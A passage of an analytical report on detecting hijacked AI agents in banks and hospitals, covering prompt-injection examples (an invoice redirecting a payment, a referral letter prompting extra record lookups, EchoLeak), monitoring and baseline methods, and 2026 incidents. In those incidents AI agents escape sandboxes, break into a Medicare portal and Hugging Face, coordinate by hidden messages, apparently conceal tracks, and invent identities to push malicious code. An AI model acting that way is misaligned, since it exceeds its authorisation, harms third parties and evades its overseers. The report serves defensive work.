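An agent often reads several records and writes something new from them. A summary of a patient's illness may contain no patient number and may not inherit the labels of the original records, even when nothing is trying to hide the data. The destination may also look normal, because an agent that handles referrals needs permission to write to other clinics. At Bunq, the harmful message went to the bank's own customer in the bank's own app, so a filter on outgoing files and emails would have had nothing to inspect.

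Bettelheim describes a 2024 leak in Ontario that involved no attacker. A meeting agent made by Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation and transcribed their discussion of seven patients. It then emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. This email probably would not have passed through a filter on the hospital's outgoing mail, since an outside service wrote and sent it.

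The filter is much more likely to catch an agent that exports labelled files in bulk. The agent in the earlier hospital example, which sent a whole ward's records to an outside address, could well have triggered such a filter.

### Payment fraud scoring

Fraud scoring rates each payment on how far it departs from the account's history and how closely it resembles known frauds. The inputs typically include the amount, recipient, device and time. If the score exceeds a threshold, the bank holds the payment or asks the customer to confirm it. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders told a banking conference that these controls were not built for software acting as the customer. An agent always uses the same device, and if it pays hundreds of suppliers at all hours, few amounts or times will look unusual.

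Suppose a bank uses an agent to pay its suppliers, including a cleaning company that sends an invoice each month. In one case, the company changes its bank account. A clerk phones to confirm the new number, enters it in the supplier register and asks the agent to pay the invoice. In the other, the clerk makes the same request without having changed the register, but the invoice contains a hidden instruction to use a different account. Only the bold row distinguishes the two payments.

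| Field | Real instruction | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Account that made the payment | Supplier-payments agent | Supplier-payments agent |
| Login | Valid token, usual server | Valid token, usual server |
| User's request | Pay the June invoice | Pay the June invoice |
| Amount | €18,400, as invoiced | €18,400, as invoiced |
| Recipient's name | The cleaning company | The cleaning company |
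| Recipient's account | Not used before | Not used before |
| Fraud score | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| **Source of the account number** | **Supplier register, changed by a named clerk** | **Text in the emailed invoice** |

The new account number is a warning sign, but it appears in both columns. If the bank lowered its threshold to hold every payment to a new account, it would stop the theft but also delay the genuine payment. A reviewer would still need the information in the last row to tell the two payments apart, and a payment system does not normally receive it.

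The extra field helps only because this bank requires changes to a supplier's account to go through the register. If the agent routinely took account numbers from invoices, the field would read "invoice" for genuine payments too.

### Audits of access to patient records

Hospital record systems log who opened which patient's record and when. Auditors or auditing software check these logs for staff who opened the record of a patient they had no part in caring for, and for signs of curiosity, such as opening the record of a colleague, a relative or a celebrity. They may also flag an account that opens an unusually large number of records.

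An agent that serves a whole clinic has a reason to open any of its patients' records, and it has no relatives or colleagues whose records it might snoop on. It may also open hundreds of records every night to prepare for the next day, so counting the records it opens is less useful for detecting misuse. Bettelheim reports that experts warn an outsider could inject prompts into an agent working under a physician's supervision and have it look up sensitive information.

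A physician's agent might open the medication history of patient B, who has an appointment tomorrow, in two situations. In one, the physician has asked it to check B's medication. In the other, the physician has asked it to summarise a referral letter about a different patient, A, and hidden text in the letter causes the agent to open B's history as well.

| Field | Real instruction | Injected instruction |
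|---|---|---|
| Time | 16:42 | 16:42 |
| Account | Clinic's agent, for the physician | Clinic's agent, for the physician |
| Record opened | Patient B, medication history | Patient B, medication history |
| Patient under the physician's care | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded purpose | Treatment | Treatment |
| **Request behind the call** | **Physician's message about patient B** | **Text in patient A's referral letter** |

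The record system can supply every row except the last, which has to come from the host's logs. The hospital's auditors may never see those logs. If the agent signs in with the physician's own account, the second row shows only the physician's name. That problem belongs with the requirements for audit trails.

Auditors could compare the patients in the physician's request with the records the agent opened. This comparison would expose the second case, where the physician asked only about patient A. It would be less reliable for a request such as "prepare everyone on tomorrow's list", because patient B is on the list and the request would cover the injected call.

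### Analytics of user behaviour

User behaviour analytics builds a profile of each account, often alongside a profile of people in similar jobs, and flags activity that departs from it. This can reveal misuse even when every action is permitted, but it depends on the account having habits that belong to one person.

Amouyal and colleagues built a simulated company around such habits, giving each employee fixed network addresses, known devices and a usual mix of applications. The simulator also adds harmless activity that resembles an attack, including late-night sessions and bulk file operations. A real agent might do both every night. If a hospital monitored that agent using a profile designed for office staff, either the agent would set off alarms constantly or staff would relax the limits until the alarms stopped.

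LEGION itself tests what happens after an alarm. An AI investigator receives a brief alert, usually with one starting clue such as an email address, and searches the company's logs for the rest of the attack. The main measures are:

- Event recall is the share of the attack's recorded events that the investigator brings up during its search.
- Findings recall is the share of the conclusions expected by an expert that appear in its report.
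- Indicator recall is the share of the attack's known traces, such as network addresses and web domains, that the report names.
- Indicator precision is the share of the traces named in the report that really belong to the attack.

Amouyal and colleagues ran 74 attack scenarios in a simulated health care company with about 600,000 log events, and ran half of them in a larger company. They tested five investigator designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, now an older model. Average event recall ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 and findings recall from 0.91 to 0.96. Indicator recall was 0.82–0.88, but 28–39% of the traces the investigators attributed to the attack were unrelated to it (indicator precision of 0.61–0.72).

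The investigators did much worse on thefts by insiders with valid credentials:

| Scenario | Event recall | Findings recall |
|---|---|---|
| Employee downloads files in bulk before resigning | 50–66% | 52–72% |
| Theft of source code with a developer's credentials | 56–83% | 57–83% |

Every action in these scenarios used legitimate access. The evidence was unusual volume, a repository outside the person's work, or activity at an odd hour, and the investigators did not reliably combine these signs. They had similar trouble with a fraud in which an attacker sent plausible emails over several weeks to redirect an invoice payment. Event recall in that case was 37–76%.

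The results apply only indirectly to compromised agents, because none of the scenarios contains one. But the investigators already had an alert and could compare activity with employees' regular habits, advantages that a bank or hospital may lack. Amouyal and colleagues, who work for the security company Legion Security, found that tripling the harmless but suspicious activity made little difference overall, with event recall for one design falling only from 0.91 to 0.90. Newer models may well do better than the ones they tested.

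### How far the comparison with human insiders goes

Much of what organisations have learned from decades of dealing with dishonest employees also applies to compromised AI agents. Like an agent, a dishonest employee has a genuine login, proper permissions and a reason to be in the system. A second approver for large payments, narrow permissions and a limit on how many records an account can open in an hour all work regardless of why the account is misbehaving.

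In LEGION's resignation scenario, the employee downloads files over several days, so a daily review could catch the theft partway through. An agent could send out hundreds of records in minutes, too fast for a daily review, so a limit has to take effect automatically.

Accounts are also less informative for agents than for people. A human insider normally has a personal account, so security staff can compare this week's activity with last month's. Several agents may share one token, or an agent may work through an employee's account, which mixes two very different patterns of work in one profile. Agents also don't work shifts, take holidays or resign, so staff can't use these to spot suspicious activity. Their behaviour can change overnight for innocent reasons, such as the operator installing a new model.

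A compromise may also be brief. An employee who has decided to steal will probably still be a risk tomorrow, so investigators can watch for the next attempt. An agent, however, may follow an outsider's text during one task and work normally in the next, once the text has left its context window. Unless the attacker also planted text in the agent's memory, investigators may have no second attempt to observe.

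In other ways an agent is easier to monitor than an employee. No employer can record everything an employee reads or hears, but an operator can keep every document that enters an agent's context window and every call the agent then makes. The operator can also issue agents credentials that would be impractical for people. In Bettelheim's report, Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, proposes a "moat of credentials" that would let an agent do only a given task for a specified time.

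Such credentials would give the existing alarms more errors to detect. If an agent with permission to read only patient A's record tried to open patient B's, the record system would deny access and log an error, which ordinary monitoring can pick up. But the agent's task was to pay the cleaning company's invoice, so the diverted payment would still go through unless the credential also specified the recipient's account.

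## How have real incidents come to light, and after how long?

Three incidents from the summer of 2026 have public timelines that show how long an agent's harmful activity went unnoticed. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal, a group of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked an open-source software project.

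These agents went far beyond what their operators intended while pursuing tasks the operators had set, but no outsider had hijacked them. The incidents are therefore evidence of how slowly people notice what agents do, but not of how often hijacking occurs.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, where it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an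 account or password. It read parts of the server's internal files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team found it while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI was doing that review because of the Hugging Face break-in.

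OpenAI took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and began assessing the message on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

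The breach came to light through OpenAI's own stored copy of the run. Services Australia could test whether the flaw existed, but a test would not show that anyone had used it, and the published timeline lists no alarm at the agency before the email. Bettelheim cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, as saying that the agent appeared to try to conceal its tracks, which would make the operator's copy even more important. An operator that deleted its run records after 30 days could not have found this breach by looking back in August.

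The agent also interacted with the government sites of Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, according to *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that should have had no direct internet access got online on 8 July through Artifactory, which supplied their software packages. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets, might hold answers to the test. On 11 July, one agent made a Hugging Face server expose its internal settings, including credentials. By 13 July, agents had run their own commands on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

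Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a correlation between several signals exposed it. Its staff then used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours rather than the usual days. They had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands.

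The date of the first alarm is unclear. The disclosure dates the detection to "earlier this week", a week that began on Monday 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, detection would have been around 11 July. Either way, Hugging Face discovered the break-in within days but did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

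OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, which came from later test runs. While investigating that alert on 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The match between the two companies' records confirmed the link between OpenAI's agents and the break-in, nine days after the first disclosure of credentials. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* likewise cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed well after the threat was contained.

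Monitoring had in fact raised alarms earlier:

- In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another in Artifactory and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after Artifactory had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

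Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the messages at the time, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier reaction. Much of the delay therefore came from the time it took to understand the alarms, so a bank that bought a better detector might still have the same problem.

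The messages are also the part of the incident that most resembles misuse of a trusted tool. Many test runs shared one Artifactory credential, which the agents used to build their message board without exploiting any flaw. According to an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack (reported in Goli, 2026, *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*).

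OpenAI says that messages from other agents caused models to deviate from their goal. This is close to indirect prompt injection, because text an agent read changed what it did. But the messages came from the same operator's agents, not outsiders, so this falls outside the definition of compromise used so far.

OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer that it offers to customers on some of the recorded runs, and the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. That suggests the traces contained enough evidence to raise an alarm at the time. However, OpenAI already knew these runs were harmful when it tested the reviewer on them, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Redwood Research took no payment for its independent investigation, but it did not examine OpenAI's own investigation process, so the dates when OpenAI noticed each event come mainly from OpenAI's account.

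### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

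On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's transcript within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

Goli presents this hour as a sign of how valuable such visibility is. The response was impressively fast, but the hour is counted from the alert. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so the delay from the first action was about three days.

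The discovery also depended on the agent's choice to use Tor to get around network restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the software project. An ordinary connection would not have set off that alarm. The institute acknowledges that it had only general monitoring and nothing built to watch the exercise as it ran. Staff learned the full extent only when they reviewed the transcripts of all the runs, by automated scanning and by hand. They are now auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

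### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Salesloft's Drift is a chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records, and Drift held a token for each connection. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in August 2025 that a thief had used these tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

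The thief used stolen tokens to call Salesforce directly, and so did not need to hijack Drift's model. But Salesforce received valid credentials for an application its customers had approved, just as it would from a hijacked agent. The thief deleted the jobs that had run the searches, but Salesforce's logs survived, and customers could use them to work out what the thief had taken. The internet company Cloudflare, one of the victims, learned of the problem from the vendors on 23 August, after its data had been stolen.

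The start date is debatable. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, later found that the intruder had accessed Salesloft's code repositories between March and June. Counted from March, the delay was about five months rather than 12 days.

### EchoLeak, a flaw without a known victim

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's work files and messages. Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, found it before any known attacker did. A crafted email could make Copilot leak confidential data when it retrieved the email to answer one of the user's questions. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything.

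Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published its findings in June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Like the Bunq test, EchoLeak shows that an attack was possible, but it has no first harmful action from which to measure detection time.

### The delays compared

| Incident | First harmful action | Operator learned of it | Affected organisation learned of it | Record that settled it |
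|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August (54 days) | 11 September (84 days) | OpenAI's stored record of the run |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July (9 days) | By 16 July (5 days at most) | Matching credentials and server name in both companies' records |
| AISI test | 25 July 2026 | 28 July (3 days) | Maintainer rejected the code during the attack | Transcripts of the runs |
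| Salesloft Drift | 8 August 2025 | By 20 August (12 days) | 23 August, at Cloudflare (15 days) | Salesforce's logs |
| EchoLeak | None known | January 2025, from researchers | No known victim | Researchers' demonstration |

For the Hugging Face break-in, the table measures delay from the first disclosure of the company's credentials. OpenAI's delay would be much longer if measured from the agents' first unauthorised internet access in May.

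These figures don't apply directly to a bank or hospital. The agents at OpenAI and AISI scanned networks, created administrator accounts and used Tor, all of which ordinary security tools can recognise. A hijacked agent that makes one well-formed payment does none of this, so its operator could easily take longer to notice.

On the other hand, research systems often lack the safeguards that companies put around live services, and a bank's customers complain when money goes missing. A cleaning company whose payment went to the wrong account will eventually ask about its invoice, but a patient may never find out that an agent sent their medical history to a stranger. I expect most diverted payments to surface within weeks and leaks of private information to take much longer, but no public data on hijacked agents can test this.

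### Confirmed hijackings in finance and healthcare

None of the incidents above is a confirmed hijacking of a working agent at a bank or hospital, and neither Bettelheim's article on hospitals nor Mills's report on banks describes one.

There may still be a case that drew little attention or that a bank settled privately. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks on AI agents. This is evidence that they intend to attack, but it doesn't show that any attack has succeeded.

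### Why public cases understate the problem

A case becomes public only if someone notices it, recognises that an agent was involved and tells others. Some cases are lost at each of these steps. A bank may record a diverted payment as ordinary invoice fraud, and a hospital may blame a misdirected record on a clerk's mistake. Even a correctly identified case may stay private unless the law requires disclosure, and whether it does depends on the country and the kind of data.

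The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707, dated 18 June 2026. In July the catalogue had no entry for the breach, because even OpenAI did not yet know about it.

The delays in the table also probably understate how long discovery usually takes, because hijackings that take longer to discover are more likely to be still unknown. Suppose 100 hijackings occur evenly over a year, and operators discover half of them after a week and the other half after nine months. At the end of the year, operators know about roughly 49 of the first kind but only 12 of the second, those from the first three months. About 80% of the known cases have a delay of one week, although the true share is 50%. Hijackings that nobody ever discovers would not appear in the figures at all.

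### Why vendors' totals may overstate it

Security vendors usually count what their products flag, and injection filters mostly flag attempts. Counting every attempt in the Gray Swan competition as a compromise would have given a total about 31 times too high. Vendors also benefit from large numbers, though they can make this error in good faith.

The choice of unit can matter even more. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took 17,600 actions, most of them unsuccessful, in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack could be counted as 17,600 malicious actions, about 700 attacking agents or one incident. AISI's 19 actions came from 10 runs, and most were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. A comparison between two years or two vendors is meaningless unless both counts use the same unit.

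Totals can also mix different kinds of failure. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) drew attention to an assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The agent harmed that customer, but nobody had attacked it. The AI Incident Database also includes a phishing campaign that purportedly used AI to impersonate Australian government services, but may not have involved an agent. Neither case should count towards a total of compromised agents, although both belong in a catalogue of harms from AI.

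A count of incidents is not a rate in any case, because a rate also needs the number of runs that someone checked. AISI can say that agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs because its staff reviewed all 122. A bank could do something similar with a random sample of its agent's traces. If reviewers examine *n* tasks and find no hijacking, the highest rate *p* still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

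$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 3,000 clean traces, *p* is about 0.1%. An agent that handles a million tasks a year could still have been hijacked in as many as 1,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that reviewers would recognise a hijacking, but they might miss one that involved a payment with a plausible supplier and a valid login.

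## How is a behavioural baseline for an agent built, and why do so few operators have one?

A behavioural baseline is a model of what an agent normally does. A detector compares new activity with the baseline and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a threshold. Because the baseline describes ordinary work rather than known attacks, the detector can reveal an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also raises alarms about harmless work that is new.

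### From profiles of people to profiles of programs

Dorothy Denning set out the general approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that people who exploit a system's weaknesses use it abnormally, so she proposed keeping a statistical profile of each user's habits and checking new log entries against it. One of her tests flags any value more than *d* standard deviations from the mean of past values. It works for any distribution because, by Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of the values lie that far from the mean.

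In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues profiled programs instead of people. They chose programs that run with high privileges, whose behaviour is narrower than a person's and changes less over time. They mainly studied sendmail, which delivers email. They sent it 112 artificial messages and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open or read a file. Short sequences of these calls were very regular, and a database of about 1,500 entries covered them. Roughly 5–32% of the sequences from other programs did not match the database.

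The method ignored the arguments of each call, such as which file the program opened. Forrest and colleagues conceded that it would have difficulty detecting an intruder who had obtained another user's password.

An agent falls between Denning's users and Forrest's programs. It has a fixed list of tools, but what it does with them depends on what it reads. *AgentSpy* (2026) records the system calls and network traffic of every process an agent starts, much as Forrest's group did for sendmail. A summary of the commands, files and network hosts in each run distinguished runs of different tasks in 92.2% of comparisons. Such a record suits agents that run commands on their own computer. For an agent that pays invoices through a bank's server, it would show a connection to the server but probably not the recipient's account number.

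### Whose behaviour, which features and what period

Suppose a hospital's agent sends appointment reminders, which take about four patient records per task, and prepares clinic lists, which take about 40. With a single baseline, reading 40 records to send one reminder would look normal. Separate baselines solve this, but each rests on fewer traces, and the hospital needs a reliable way to label the tasks. The same trade-off applies to separating baselines by agent version or by the user served, since an oncologist's agent opens different records from a physiotherapist's.

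*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a design developed at the US bank Wells Fargo for logins by people and automated services. It keeps a baseline for each user, role and device, and also compares users with others in the same role. The detector did slightly worse than two simple alternatives in its one test on real attacks, so the design is more useful as a careful list of choices than as evidence that those choices work. Peer comparison is also weaker for agents than for people, because if one malicious email reaches every copy of an agent, all the copies may change together and none will stand out.

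A baseline that is too broad can miss a large theft. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detectors in a simulated company with 200 employees. The detectors missed thefts that showed up only as a large volume of data in one log, until Canale added a separate baseline for each combination of account, database table and hour.

The simplest features are counts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) uses ten features that do not record which tools the agent called, including the length of the trace, the number of different tools, the share of calls to tools with a word such as "send" or "delete" in their names, and the length of the results. An operator can add which tools the agent called, then the arguments, then the source of each argument. Each addition supplies more evidence but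 ties the baseline more closely to one agent. A baseline without arguments cannot capture the altered account number in the cleaning company's invoice, because that number is an argument.

Ghantasala and colleagues suggest calculating the baseline from the last 14 days of activity and updating it daily. That window would never contain the previous run of a monthly job, so an agent that files a report on the last day of each month would look abnormal every time. A window of several months would include earlier reports but might also include the behaviour of an older model. One solution is to start the window at the agent's last major change and list known periodic jobs separately, as the Wells Fargo design does with events such as quarter-end processing.

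### Four methods of comparison

**First-seen events.** The detector keeps a list of pairs that have occurred, such as an agent and a recipient it has paid, and flags any new pair. It needs only one event to raise an alarm, but harmless, rare events may be missing from the list. Suppose an agent has 50 legitimate actions that each occur in one task out of 500. After 1,300 tasks, each action still has a 7% chance of never having occurred, so about four will be missing from the list and will set off false alarms when they first occur.

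A graded version scores how rare a value is. Ghantasala and colleagues use

$$-\log\frac{n+1}{N+K},$$

where *n* is the number of times the value has occurred, *N* is the number of events and *K* the number of distinct values. If an agent has made 500 payments to 50 accounts, an account it has paid 100 times scores 1.7 and one it has never paid scores 6.3. The cleaning company's altered account would score 6.3, but so would a genuine new account.

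**Deviation scores.** The detector measures how far a number lies from its average, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If an agent reads an average of 4 patient records per task, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a task in which it reads 40 records is (40 − 4)/1.5 = 24 standard deviations above the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one task in 576 could be that far from the average, and for most realistic distributions the share would be far smaller. This still does not prove a compromise, since a clerk may have asked for something unusual.

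The altered payment, by contrast, scores about zero on both numbers, because the agent makes one payment, as it does in every such task, and the amount is the usual €18,400. Adding more counts would not improve the result, because nothing about the payment is unusually large or small.

**Outlier detection on activity windows.** Here the detector summarises each hour of activity as a list of numbers, such as records read, messages sent and calls refused, and looks for hours with an unusual combination. A common tool is the isolation forest. It repeatedly picks a feature and a cut-off at random and divides the data, until each hour is alone in its group. Unusual hours become isolated after fewer divisions. If *h* is the average number of divisions over many random trees, the score is

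$$s = 2^{-h/c(n)},$$

where *c*(*n*) is a normalising constant that depends on the sample size *n*. For samples of 256 hours it is about 10.2. An hour that becomes isolated after four divisions then scores 0.76, and one that takes twelve scores 0.44.

The method can flag an hour in which several features are each only slightly high. But one diverted payment among hundreds in an hour barely changes the summary. The operator also has to choose a threshold. Ghantasala and colleagues base it on how many alarms staff can review, so a team that can review 10 of 2,000 windows a day would flag the highest-scoring 0.5%. This keeps the workload steady, but the team gets about ten alarms a day even without an attack.

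**Sequence models** learn the order of an agent's actions. Forrest and colleagues recorded, for each system call, which calls had followed it one, two and three places later. In their worked example, a trace of eight calls has 18 such pairs. Replacing one call in the middle creates four pairs that are not in the recorded set, a mismatch of 22%. Canale's version flags an event that is not among the likely successors of the previous two.

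Some newer detectors use the same idea with more complex models. ChainWatch, which *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes, uses a hidden Markov model, which treats MCP tool calls as visible signs of six attack stages that are not observed directly. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) trains a neural network to compress and reconstruct sequences of steps, and treats a badly reconstructed sequence as unusual. The network also learns whether the steps fit the task, so it can expose a well-ordered sequence that belongs to a different job.

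Applied to the two examples, the four methods would probably give these results:

| Method | 40 records in a task that usually needs 4 | One payment to an altered account |
|---|---|---|
| First-seen events | No alarm, if the agent has opened these patients' records before | Alarm, but also for a genuine change of account |
| Deviation scores | Strong alarm | No alarm |
| Outlier detection by hour | Alarm, unless other tasks that hour were just as large | No alarm |
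| Sequence models | Alarm only if long runs of reads are unusual | No alarm, because the calls and their order are the same |

### TraceAegis and the clinic agent

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, October 2025), from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, presents a more specialised method. One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It reads a patient's description of their symptoms, fetches a list of accepted symptom keywords, gets department recommendations from a triage tool, and collects a checklist for the visit from each department. There are 18 department servers, plus one for reading and writing files.

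TraceAegis builds its baseline in four steps and then uses it to check new traces.

1. **Collecting tool calls.** A gateway between the agent and its tools records each call's input, output and position in the sequence. The method needs neither the agent's prompts nor its reasoning.

2. **Ordering tools into levels.** An algorithm goes through traces known to be normal and places each tool according to the earliest position at which it appears. It then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the traces. Take a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress. In one trace, the agent fetches the keywords, gets the recommendations, and then consults orthopaedics followed by psychiatry. In another, it consults psychiatry first. The keyword tool goes on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2, and both departments on level 3, where their order does not matter.

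3. **Splitting traces into units.** The algorithm breaks each trace into the shortest complete paths through the levels. The ankle patient's trace becomes two units, one ending at orthopaedics and the other at psychiatry. This greatly reduces how much the baseline has to contain. With 18 departments, there are 306 ways to visit two of them in order, but only 18 units.

4. **Generalising rules.** A language model extracts a rule from each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges rules of the same type. If another patient with arm pain went to orthopaedics, the merged rule accepts either symptom. The instructions to the model tell it to keep the conditions found in most examples and drop outliers.

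TraceAegis then checks the structure of a new trace. If the agent consults orthopaedics before it has fetched the keywords, the trace contains a unit the baseline lacks, and TraceAegis flags it. If the structure is familiar, a language model checks the meaning by comparing the conditions with the rule. A trace that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this check, even though the agent has used the same tools in the same order many times.

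Unlike a pure sequence model, TraceAegis also checks meaning, but this check is quite tolerant. Two sets of conditions match if at least one item in one set is similar to an item in the other, and extra items do not count against the trace. This tolerance makes sense for symptoms, which patients describe in many ways, but is less suited to account numbers, where a single changed digit matters and no general rule determines which number is right.

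For testing, Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that submits purchase requests at a car manufacturer.

| | Clinic agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traces | 1,300 (4.7 calls on average) | 1,300 (9.0 calls) |
| Abnormal, with an unfamiliar sequence | 150 (3.4 calls) | 150 (7.3 calls) |
| Abnormal, with a familiar sequence | 150 (6.6 calls) | 150 (10.2 calls) |

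The unfamiliar sequences came from requests outside the agent's purpose, such as a search for sensitive files, and from tool results containing malicious instructions. Liu and colleagues created the familiar sequences by making small changes that broke the link between steps. In the clinic, for example, the triage tool recommended psychiatry for back pain.

Many of these traces are not hijackings as defined earlier, because they began with an improper user request or a faulty recommendation. The abnormal traces also differ from the normal ones in average length, so a detector might catch some of them by counting calls. Both agents follow a fixed workflow, the easiest case for this method. The comparison of detectors covers how accurately TraceAegis flags the traces.

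### What the methods of 2026 add

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the baseline to several agents that pass work to one another. It represents each run as a graph, where the nodes are planning steps, tool calls and messages, and the edges show order, delegation and data flow. Training uses only harmless runs. For each run, Skynet makes some altered copies that follow the rules of normal work and others that break them, for example by taking data from an unexpected source. A neural network learns to place the copies that follow the rules close to the original and those that break them far away.

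Harmless work can take very different forms, so Skynet groups the results into *K* "modes", each with a centre *c*ₖ. The score of a new run *G* is its squared distance from the nearest centre,

$$S(G)=\min_k \lVert z(G)-c_k\rVert^2,$$

where *z*(*G*) is the position the network gives it. An operator willing to accept alarms on 1% of harmless runs sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores. With a single centre, a legitimate but less common type of task would look abnormal simply because it lay far from the average. Skynet needs more data than TraceAegis, however, including records of the agents' planning.

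Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, deal most directly with the altered payment, because they record where each argument came from. Their detector handles a proposed action in up to three stages:

- A classifier compares the pattern of calls and argument sources with earlier runs. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
- If the action is ambiguous, a list of known values allows it when the sensitive arguments are familiar and come from a trusted source.
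- A language model judges the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

In the cleaning company example, the genuine account number comes from the supplier register and the false one from an emailed invoice. Both accounts are new to the agent, so a first-seen detector flags both payments and the other three methods flag neither. Agent-Sentry can tell the payments apart by where the account numbers came from. But it might not block the false payment, because the clerk asked the agent to "pay the June invoice" and a judge could reasonably conclude that the clerk wanted to pay the account on the invoice. Sequeira and colleagues exclude from their scope some ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices, and attacks that change only the agent's reply, such as the one at Bunq.

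A second weakness of Agent-Sentry is that the agent itself reports the source of each argument. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these reports are not fully trustworthy on their own. Having the surrounding software trace the sources would be safer, but this is difficult when the model has rewritten or combined the original text.

### How many operators have a baseline?

No independent survey appears to have asked operators whether they keep a baseline for their agents. The closest figures come from vendors. Most health care leaders in the Imprivata survey were confident that they could see what agents do, but an operator can see an agent's actions without having a model of which ones are normal.

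Vendor surveys give a rough upper limit on how many operators have a baseline. In both Imprivata's and Microsoft's, fewer than a third of health care organisations had agents in production, and the rest cannot yet have a baseline drawn from live work. Beyond these surveys, the view that few operators have one is inferred from how new the methods are and the practical obstacles to using them.

### New agents and open-ended tasks

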